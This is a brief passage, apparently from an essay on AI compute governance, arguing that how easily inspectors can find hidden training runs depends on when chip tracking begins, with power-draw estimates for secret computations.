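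How easily inspectors could find a hidden computation therefore depends on when an agreement starts tracking chips. If tracking began soon and worked, any hidden chips would be from today's generations and no more efficient than they are now. A secret run of 10^26 FP16 operations on H100s would still draw about 10 megawatts for a year, however good the newest chips became. If tracking began only after chips had come close to the efficiency ceiling, inspectors might have to search for sites that draw 50 kilowatts.
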